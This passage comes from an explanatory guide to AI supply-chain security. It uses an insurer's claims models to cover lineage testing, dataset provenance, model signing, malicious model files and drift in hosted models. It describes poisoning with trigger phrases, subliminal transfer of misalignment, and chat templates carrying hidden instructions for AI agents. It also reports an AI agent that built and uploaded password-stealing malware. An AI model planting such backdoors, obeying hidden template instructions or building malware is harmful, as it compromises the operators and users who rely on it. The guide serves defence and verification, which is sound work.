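Someone disguising a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version. In many language models each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a copier must shuffle both sets the same way to keep the model working. The second version matches the two models' units using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. For the 141 pairs of unrelated models, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For every related pair, they were close to zero, even after the researchers retrained individual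 layers from scratch. But this version has no mathematical guarantee, and both versions treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher.

Other methods feed the same texts to both models and compare their internal states. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on 56 models from seven families. The methods recognised every related pair but also flagged between 71% and 100% of the unrelated pairs as related. Part of the cause is a measurement error. With 200 texts, each represented by a very long list of numbers, a common similarity measure gave two sets of random noise a score of 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the error did not solve the problem, because models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways. After correction, one small Qwen model still looked more like a separately trained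 Qwen model than like its own fine-tuned version. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms, but where the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap, no cut-off removes every error.

Tang and colleagues' own method ignores what the internal states contain and measures how much each layer changes them. For each text and layer it computes

size of the change ÷ size of the state before the change

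and also records how that ratio moves from one layer to the next and how far the state has travelled since the start. Two models count as related if their patterns have a similarity of at least 0.5. The method made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. That is the best result of the six methods they compared, but all 672 unrelated pairs come from the same seven families, so the test was less varied than the number suggests. Two methods that compare weights directly also raised no false alarms, and missed 6% to 8% of related pairs.

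An operator without a research team could use modelDNA, a free tool that reads a sample of a model's weights and compares it with 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, the tool picked the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, as they caution. A tool that missed one derived model in five would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time.

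modelDNA can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. A merge is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so a sample of the merged weights is roughly the same average of the parents' samples, and ordinary regression recovers the proportions. For one model with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and an incomplete list can produce misleading proportions. modelDNA also found no match for a model whose makers had added layers to its parent, and it cannot detect distillation.

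A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, so the result is evidence of a shared origin, though not proof. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's.

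### Tests that use only outputs

The insurer cannot run these tests on its hosted language model because it has no access to the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They send the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, choosing prompts whose next word is hard to predict, and count how often both models continue with the same *token* (a word or piece of a word). They repeat the count with unrelated control models. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control, the test classifies the suspect as derived from that parent.

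In a test on more than 600 models, 5% to 10% of the derivations the method reported were wrong, and it missed 10% to 20% of the real ones. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind typical commercial services, so the error rates may not carry over. Two unrelated models built for the same speciality can agree enough to look related, especially if the controls are general-purpose models. Extensive further training can also hide a real relationship. Composer 2 might have been a difficult case because Cursor says most of the computing used to train it came after Kimi.

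A developer can get much stronger evidence that a suspect model was derived from its base model if it kept an ordered list of the base model's training texts. Language models remember text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures the rank correlation between each text's position in training and the probability that the suspect model gives it. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should show no correlation. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, all but six had a p-value of about one in 100 million or lower. The test can take millions of tokens of queries, and a customer cannot run it without the developer's list.

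Kuditipudi and colleagues also found strong evidence that one model in the Pythia family, which researchers use to study training, was trained on a different version of its dataset than the one described in its documentation. Pythia's developers had published far more about their training than most companies do, so a supplier's account can be wrong even when the supplier isn't trying to conceal anything.

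Distillation is the hardest step to detect. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take outputs from each possible teacher and compare how well two versions of the suspect model predict them. A teacher's score is

prediction error of the earlier version − prediction error of the later version

so a high score means that the suspect became better at predicting that teacher. When the researchers knew that the real teacher was among the candidates, the method named it correctly for all 19 students they had trained under ordinary instructions and for seven public models.

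An auditor usually has to determine whether any of the candidates was a teacher. The method's accuracy on that question was 82.9% for unfamiliar students and 60.5% for unfamiliar teachers, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also needs token probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect model, which many providers do not offer. Its accuracy at identifying the teacher fell to zero when the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning. Many commercial providers also hide their models' reasoning. An operator using a hosted model will usually have to rely on the supplier's written answer about distillation.

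### Where a dataset came from

There is no equivalent of a weight test for datasets, so an operator has to reconstruct their history from documents and samples. The history should cover six things, for which SPDX and the G7 list mostly have fields:

- **Source.** The insurer's own archive, another company's files and a public website carry different risks.
- **Collection method.** Anyone who can post on a website can add to a dataset that someone scrapes from it.
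- **Processing.** Removing duplicates or translating text can introduce errors, and each tool or contractor involved had a chance to alter the data.
- **Labelling.** A careless or dishonest labeller can do as much damage as a false claim form.
- **Licence.** The licence on the whole collection may differ from the terms on the material inside it.
- **Synthetic origin.** If a model wrote some of the examples, training on them is a form of distillation, and the record should identify that model.

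Public records of dataset licences are often missing or wrong. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and over half of the licences that did appear were wrong. Going back to the original papers and pages reduced the share without a licence to about 30%. This was slow, but it shows that much of the missing information can be found.

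A dataset's licence can be correct and still mislead, because it may not reflect restrictions on the content the dataset contains. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the underlying content carried restrictions on commercial use. An insurer that read only a dataset's licence would often miss those restrictions.

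An operator can also compare a dataset with its claimed source. The insurer could look up a small sample of the 212,000 training claims in its own archive, but this would be a weak check. If someone had planted 250 false claims, a random sample of 200 would have a 79% chance of containing none of them. Matching the whole file against the archive by computer would be better, and would take fairly little effort for records the insurer already holds.

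### When inspection finds nothing

The origin of a dataset or model matters even when the dataset looks clean and the model passes its tests, mainly because some kinds of tampering are very hard to find by inspection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted documents in their training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control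 a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The experiment planted only a simple behaviour, gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. Later safety training might also remove such a trigger. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to the insurer's situation, but nobody has shown that 250 false claims would be enough to corrupt its adapter.

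Reading every example in a dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another version, the model that wrote the numbers had learned to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, but the model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, against less than 1% for comparison models.

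These were artificial tasks, and the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Lineage is therefore part of an operator's safety check on synthetic data, because the same list of numbers could be harmless to one model and change the behaviour of another. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) add further evidence that harmful training data can escape screening.

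An operator who knows where data came from can identify who had the opportunity to tamper with the data and which models to check if a warning comes later, although a known origin does not prove that the data are clean.

### A rule for unknown provenance

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a copy of the joint guidance described earlier, recommends avoiding unknown sources and treating everything from the web as untrusted. This is a sensible default, but an operator who followed it strictly could use very few language models, because most developers do not fully disclose their training data. An operator therefore needs a rule for gaps that remain after it has asked the supplier and made the obvious checks. It can work through four responses in order:

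1. **Refuse** the dependency if the supplier gave a false account and cannot explain it, or if a law or contract requires proof of origin that nobody can provide. Also refuse a high-tier dependency if a better-documented alternative does the job about as well.
2. **Restrict access** if the operator can limit the harm from the worst plausible behaviour, for example by adding a human check or removing a permission.
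3. **Test further** if there is a test whose result would change the decision. The operator should write down beforehand which result would lead to refusal.
4. **Accept with a named owner** if the remaining risk is tolerable. The owner records what is unknown, why the operator accepted it and when the acceptance expires.

Restricting, testing and accepting can all apply to the same dependency. For a low-tier dependency, the operator can usually go straight to acceptance.

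Suppose the publisher of the insurer's classifier describes the open-weight model as a fine-tuned version of a well-known base model. The insurer holds the weights, so it runs a weight test, which supports this description. The base model's training data remain undisclosed. The insurer tries an alternative with published training data, but it sorts claims noticeably worse. The insurer therefore restricts the original classifier rather than refusing it, by sending a handler a random one in twenty of the claims the classifier passes as routine. The manager of the claims triage team then accepts the remaining gap for twelve months.

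The adapter's dataset is a bigger problem. The insurer checks the 212,000 training claims against its archive and finds no match for 31,000 of them. The outside firm says it bought these from a data broker to add examples of unusual travel claims. It cannot say which insurer they came from, whether a model wrote some of them, or whether the people whose medical details appear in them agreed to this use.

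The insurer refuses the 31,000 claims. The dataset is in the high tier, and the firm can train a new adapter on the other 181,000. Version 3 of the adapter was trained on the purchased claims, so the insurer has to stop using it too. The insurer's records show that version 2 was not, so it goes back to that version while it waits.

Once version 4 arrives, the insurer runs it and version 3 on the same past claims, but doesn't use version 3 for live decisions. The joint guidance recommends such comparisons because a model trained on compromised data may give noticeably different results from the others. Handlers review the claims that version 3 classified as routine and version 4 flags as doubtful. Most will probably be ordinary borderline cases, but if several contain the same odd phrase, the insurer should recheck what it paid on them.

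## Checking that the files in use are the files approved

When version 4 of the adapter arrives, the insurer has to confirm that the outside firm made the file and that nobody altered it on the way. After approving the file, the insurer has to confirm that its servers keep loading that same file. The same checks apply to the classifier's weights and its *tokenizer*, the file that sets how the model splits text into tokens. The hosted language model needs other methods because the insurer has no file to hash.

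### The verification procedure

An operator should keep a new download on an isolated machine and not load it until it has passed the first five of these steps.

1. **Fetch by exact commit.** A model's name on a hub usually leads to the newest version, which the owner can replace at any time, whereas a commit hash always leads to the same files.
2. **Hash every file into a manifest.** The *manifest* lists each file's path and SHA-256 hash. It covers settings, tokenizer, templates and code as well as weights. If the operator has approved this version before, any missing, altered or extra file is a reason to stop.
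3. **Check the signature and the signer's identity.** The operator should learn which identity to expect from a contract or the publisher's own website, since an attacker who controls the download page can put any name there.
4. **Check the attestation.** An *attestation* is a signed statement about how, where and from what someone produced a file. For version 4 it should give the hashes of the agreed base model and of the dataset of 181,000 claims. If the firm had trained on the old dataset by mistake, including the 31,000 claims that the insurer refused, the dataset's hash would not match.
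5. **Scan.** The operator runs malware scanners, refuses unsafe file formats, and has someone read any custom code and the chat template.
6. **Store an internal copy.** Servers load the model from this copy and never from the hub, so the system keeps working if the publisher deletes the original.
7. **Verify again at load.** The server recalculates the hashes just before it reads the model into memory, and refuses to start if any of them differs from the manifest.

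CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, also recommends checking files both right after download and just before loading.

Many publishers supply no signature or attestation. The operator can record that these are missing and still carry out the other five steps, which need no help from the publisher. Anyone who can edit both the stored files and the manifest can defeat the last step, so the operator should sign its own manifest or store it where the people who manage the model files cannot edit it.

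A manifest that covers only part of a model is much weaker than one that covers every file. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier that hashed every file accepted the original model and rejected a copy with six altered blocks of weights. Hashing only the model's memory table would have missed the change, because the altered weights were elsewhere.

### How model signing works

A large model can consist of dozens of files. If a publisher signs each one separately, someone can combine validly signed files from different releases into a model that the publisher never tested. If the publisher signs them all as one package, a user who needs two files has to download and check everything. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format that avoids both problems by signing a manifest of the model's files.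 The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published it in June 2025.

Publishers can use OMS with *Sigstore*, a signing service that doesn't require them to look after a long-lived key. Signing then takes five steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes each file and writes the paths and hashes into a manifest. It can hash portions of a very large file separately, so that several processors share the work.
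2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub or its own company login. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the manifest. Because the manifest contains every file's hash, one signature covers them all.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly remove an entry.
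5. The software packs the manifest, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry into a single file, the *bundle*. The publisher puts the bundle next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.

The operator's software checks that the certificate names the expected identity and identity provider, that the signature matches the manifest, and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on one of IBM's Granite models. The original model passed verification, but it failed after the demonstrator deleted one settings file.

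The short-lived certificates address a weakness of older signing methods. A company that keeps one signing key for years may lose control of it, and whoever obtains the key can sign malware in the company's name. A Sigstore certificate expires quickly, but the log shows that the signing took place while it was valid, so customers can still check the signature years later. A publisher can also use the log to notice when someone else signs in its name, but only if it watches the log, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises.

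An attacker can also log in and sign a model, and the signature will be valid for the attacker's own identity. A check that accepts any valid signature is therefore close to useless. IBM's instructions for its Granite models correctly tell users to require a signature from one particular IBM address, confirmed by IBM's own login service.

The manifest supports only the claim that these are the files the signer meant to release. CoSAI distinguishes this claim from claims about provenance (which process and inputs produced the model) and claims about properties, such as a test score. In September 2025 the OMS software did not yet support signed provenance claims. An operator that wants such claims, as the insurer does for its adapter, may have to agree on a separate document with the supplier.

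### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with control of a particular identity signed these exact files, and that nobody has changed them since. Customers then don't have to trust the hub to deliver the right files, because any change it made would invalidate the signature. When intruders breached Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Customers could have confirmed this themselves for any model its publisher had signed.

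Like a hash, the signature does not show how the model behaves or whether its publisher is honest. The verifier in *BadEngram* also cannot detect a compromised signing or build system, or changes made after verification. A malicious release of LiteLLM, the gateway package mentioned earlier, carried a valid signature. A supplier can also sign a false attestation, so CoSAI treats attestations as claims by a named party, whom the customer can stop believing if a claim proves false. That somewhat deters a firm that wants repeat business, but it does not protect the first customer the firm deceives.

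CoSAI recommends that publishers sign a model as soon as training ends. If they wait until publication, an insider could alter the model first, and the signature would cover the altered version.

A signature also does not carry over to converted copies. People who run models on their own machines often use a quantised copy, usually made by someone other than the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer GGUF files, a popular format for such copies. If an outsider could repeat the conversion from recorded information and get an identical file, that would show that nobody had tampered with the copy. An outsider could not do this for any of the 198, because none recorded the software environment that made the copy. This kind of check is well established for ordinary software, and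 independent rebuilders can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

Little information is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four repositories and succeeded with seven after working out two settings that the model pages left out. But few operators would do this for every model. It is simpler to download the signed original, quantise it in-house and record the hash of the result.

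### How many models carry signatures

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's hub, Kaggle, signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

The figures for Hugging Face are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. These signatures apply to changes to a repository and are different from OMS bundles. They were also hard to check because, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so outsiders had to rely on the website's own "verified" mark. The share may have risen since then, but an operator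 should expect most open models to arrive unsigned.

Signatures have to be checked, and Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that this is still a manual job when servers download models. Kliukovkin proposes building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models. The KServe community was still reviewing the design when the paper was written.

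The insurer cannot make the publisher of a free model sign anything. But it pays the firm that trains its adapter, so it can make a signature and an attestation conditions of delivery in the contract.

### How a model download can run code or carry instructions

People tend to think of a model as data, which a computer reads but does not obey. Many downloads contain more than that.

Some models come as *pickle* files, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain commands, and a program that opens the file may run them. PyTorch, a common library for running models, has blocked this by default since version 2.6. *Safetensors*, a newer format, holds only the weights and a description of their layout. An operator that accepts only safetensors avoids the problem without having to judge individual pickle files.

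Other repositories include custom loading code because the standard libraries do not support the model's design. The library runs this code only if the user allows it, but many users allow it without reading it. Allowing it amounts to running a stranger's program with access to every password and key on the server. An operator that needs such a model should have a programmer read the code, then allow only the exact commit the programmer read.

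A *chat template* is a small program that turns the conversation into one continuous text for the language model before each reply. It can also add sentences that the user never sees. A malicious template can use these to give the model instructions, without running any other code on the machine. The harm then depends on whether the model follows the instructions and what it has permission to do. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the template is in a separate file next to the weights.

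*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that many publishers sign the weights but leave templates and settings open to change. In that paper, signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs stopped the attack. An operator can also write or review a template itself and configure its software to ignore the one supplied with the model.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face in November 2026

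The largest published search for malicious templates took place on 26 November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how the security project Malspark's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. The word "victims" in the title is too strong. One person can download a file several times, and nobody knows how many computers the models infected, as a German report on the case, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026), points out.

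Two of the models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The trojan started only if the user ran a command that the chat template had instructed the model to display. The other three models had chat templates with hidden instructions for AI agents that can run commands.

The attacker had uploaded the two trojan models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, and replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who had downloaded a model before then had the trojan without the instruction that set it off. An operator that had pinned the first commit would have avoided the altered template, but its approved copy would still have contained the trojan, because pinning blocks later changes and doesn't remove anything the first inspection missed.

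By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick then found that Ollama, another service for sharing models, still offered one of the files under a different name, and confirmed the match by comparing hashes. An operator that keeps a manifest for each internal copy could search those manifests for the published hashes in minutes, even if an employee had renamed the files.

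ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a different campaign, which the security company JFrog reported two days before the Malspark scan. A new account had published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model but was a program for stealing passwords and keys. It tried pickle files, custom loading code and a chat template. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded it, because the agent's first test run posted the agent's own keys publicly. Five hours later the same account published a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

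Default settings would have stopped most of this. Recent versions of the standard libraries block the pickle files and restrict what a template can do, and the custom code needed the user's permission to run. Servers that processed templates without those restrictions were still exposed.

The account in the JFrog case changed its name between the two models but kept the same internal number. Account names can also pass from one owner to another. A hub address usually consists of an account name and a model name. If an owner deletes or renames an account, and the hub lets a stranger register the old name, every program that still uses the old address will fetch whatever the stranger puts there, even though the address is the same one the operator approved.

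Fetching by commit makes this much safer. The stranger's new repository will not contain the approved commit unless it holds the same files, so the download fails instead of delivering different files. A signature check also helps, because the stranger can take over the account name but not the original publisher's login. An operator that loads only from its internal copy would not be affected until its next update.

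### How well scanners perform

A scanner can fail by missing a malicious file or by raising an alarm over a harmless one. The November cases are clear misses. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the trojan models while they were online, and the weightless model in the JFrog case contained nothing for a pickle scanner to examine. These cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, which requires testing against a known set of malicious files. Neither can the Malspark scan of 572,184 chat templates. Nobody knows how many malicious models it missed, so the five it found are a minimum.

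False alarms matter because malicious models are rare. Hugging Face acknowledges in *Third-party scanner*, its page about JFrog's tool, that code inside model weights is not always malicious. If a scanner wrongly flagged one clean repository in a thousand, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms across the whole hub alongside the five real finds, and staff who had to clear them all would soon stop looking closely. At the same rate, an operator that scans 20 models a year would see a false alarm about once in 50 years.

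A model's page may also show no warning because no scan has finished. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the hub scans every file at each commit, but a file without a badge may be waiting for its scan or may have caused an error. KIberblick mentions a 2 GB size limit, although Hugging Face's page gives none. Most language-model weight files are larger than that, so an operator should scan its own copy with a tool whose limits it knows.

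Before relying on a scanner, the operator can test it on harmless files in each accepted format and size, and then on models already in use. This reveals files that the scanner silently skips, but doesn't measure how well it works against a skilled attacker. Refusing pickle files and custom code is more dependable than scanning them, because it doesn't depend on recognising malware.

### Verifying again at load

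Operators sometimes skip the last check because they expect it to be slow. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) measured a median time of 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file. At that speed, a model with 7 billion parameters, about 14 GB, would take around 43 seconds, and one ten times larger about seven minutes. The delay hardly matters for a server that starts once a week, but it matters more for a service that adds servers whenever traffic rises.

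Kliukovkin studied how to check models that servers download each time they start. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

Kliukovkin notes that another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after verification, and that restarting only the model program may reuse stored files without a new check. Giving the model program read-only access helps, but it does not prevent other programs from writing to that storage. The operator should therefore limit write access to the one process that installs approved models.

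The files can also stay the same while the software that runs them changes. Dhekne's tool records which package versions were installed when the operator saved the model, and compares them with the installed versions before loading it. The insurer's record of an approved classifier should therefore include the version of the library that runs it.

### Five ways to tamper with the claims classifier

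The table shows how far each of five attacks would get if the insurer followed the whole procedure for its classifier, the tokenizer and version 4 of the adapter.

| Tampering | Check that catches it | Why earlier checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over the publisher's hub account and replaces the classifier's weights | Fetching by exact commit, which still returns the approved files | No check comes earlier |
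| An impostor sends the insurer a false version 4 of the adapter with a valid signature | The signer's identity, which is not the firm's | The insurer has no approved hash for a new file, and the impostor's manifest matches the impostor's files |
| Malware on the firm's computer adds hidden code to the adapter before the firm signs it | The scanning step, which refuses pickle files | The firm's signature and attestation are genuine |
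| An insurer employee edits the tokenizer on a live server, so that the classifier misreads certain words | Verification at load | The file was sound when the insurer stored it |
| Between 2019 and 2024, fraudsters file several hundred small travel claims that share an odd phrase; handlers pay them, and the claims enter the training data | None | Every file is genuine and every signature is valid |

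An insurer that hashed only its weights, the files people think of first, would miss the edited tokenizer. One that accepted pickle files and relied on a scanner would probably miss the infected adapter.

The fraudsters' claims pass every check because nobody tampered with a file. They also match the insurer's archive, because the insurer did receive and pay them. Comparing version 4 with version 3 would not help much, because both versions learned from these claims. If the adapter has learned to treat the phrase as a sign of a routine claim, the insurer's best chance of noticing is its existing practice of sending a random one in twenty routine claims to a handler. If someone used the phrase in 20 new claims, there would be about a 64% chance that a handler would see at least one, but the handler might well approve it, as earlier handlers did.

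## Detecting changes in hosted models and services

The insurer has no file to hash for its hosted language model, which it knows only by the name "Scribe-L 2026-09-15". It has to rely on the provider's disclosures and the model's answers to judge whether anything behind that name has changed.

### What can change behind a model's name

An *alias* is a model name that the provider may point at a new version. A *snapshot* is a name, usually dated, that should stay on one version. Google Cloud's *Model versions* explains that its auto-updated aliases always point at the latest stable model. According to a copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" at it. Every program that used the alias got the new model, whether or not the program's operator had tested that model.

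A provider can also change how a model runs without replacing it. It can store the weights less precisely to save money, send some requests to different servers, add hidden instructions to each conversation, adjust the filters that screen questions and answers, or update the software that picks each token. In 2025, altered hidden instructions reached users of Grok on X three times. Two of these incidents were blamed at the time on rogue employees and the third on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

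### What providers promise

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and releases new versions under new IDs. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this has also applied to names without dates. Operators have to look each name up, because "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version. The promise does not cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

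In 2023, OpenAI told customers that pinned models were stable and that it would not change them in ways that affected their outputs, as quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. A later copy of OpenAI's documentation, hosted by Apidog, warns that the same prompt may work differently on another snapshot, and recommends pinning a version and testing it. OpenAI also updates some models without renaming them. For example, its release notes record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026.

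It can be hard to find out afterwards when a model alias began pointing to a different version. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer asked when "gpt-4o" had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. A reply listed the current pairings but not when each had begun. An operator should therefore use the most specific model name available and log the name returned with each response.

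### Two episodes at Anthropic

Providers can also lower a model's quality by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. The other two bugs disrupted how the model chose tokens, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

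Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It posted a public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the first bug began. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a second episode, from 4 March to 20 April 2026. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Companies that called the models directly were unaffected. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

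A promise to keep the weights fixed would not have prevented either episode. Both took weeks to sort out at a company with full access to its own models, so a customer making occasional spot checks would probably take longer. Providers' status pages may not help much at first. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, initially listed three affected parts of the API without saying whether the model was slow, failing or giving worse answers.

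### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the problem as a statistical comparison in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted reference, which can be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is

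average agreement within the first sample + average agreement within the second − 2 × average agreement between the samples

which should be close to zero if both samples came from the same model. To decide whether a value is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and see how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real change. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models the researchers had quantised or watermarked, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial *endpoints* for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one provider's address for one model). They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each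 audit cost less than $1.

Later results were less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method's power against quantised versions of smaller models was below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is what guessing would achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate. Honest services can also look different because they use different serving software. The method is better at detecting the replacement of a whole model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it detected all swaps between 13 models except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power fell to around 75%.

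### Tracking token probabilities

A language model gives every possible token a probability before it picks one, and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. They repeat this several times in each of two periods and calculate

the average, over all tokens seen, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

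They then use shuffling to judge the result, as in the previous method. The repeats are necessary because the probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, for instance because the server processes each request alongside a different set of other requests.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with their method, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

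Many operators cannot use the method, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks. A provider could also defeat the check by recognising the letter "x" and returning stored probabilities. Changes made with LoRA adapters are harder to detect because they alter the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

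Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The false-alarm rate in real use is therefore unknown, although the researchers flagged a change only when the score exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

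The method would probably have missed Anthropic's misrouting bug during its first weeks. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, a day's 24 hourly checks would have had about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and one abnormal reply would barely have changed the average.

### Prompts that sit between two answers

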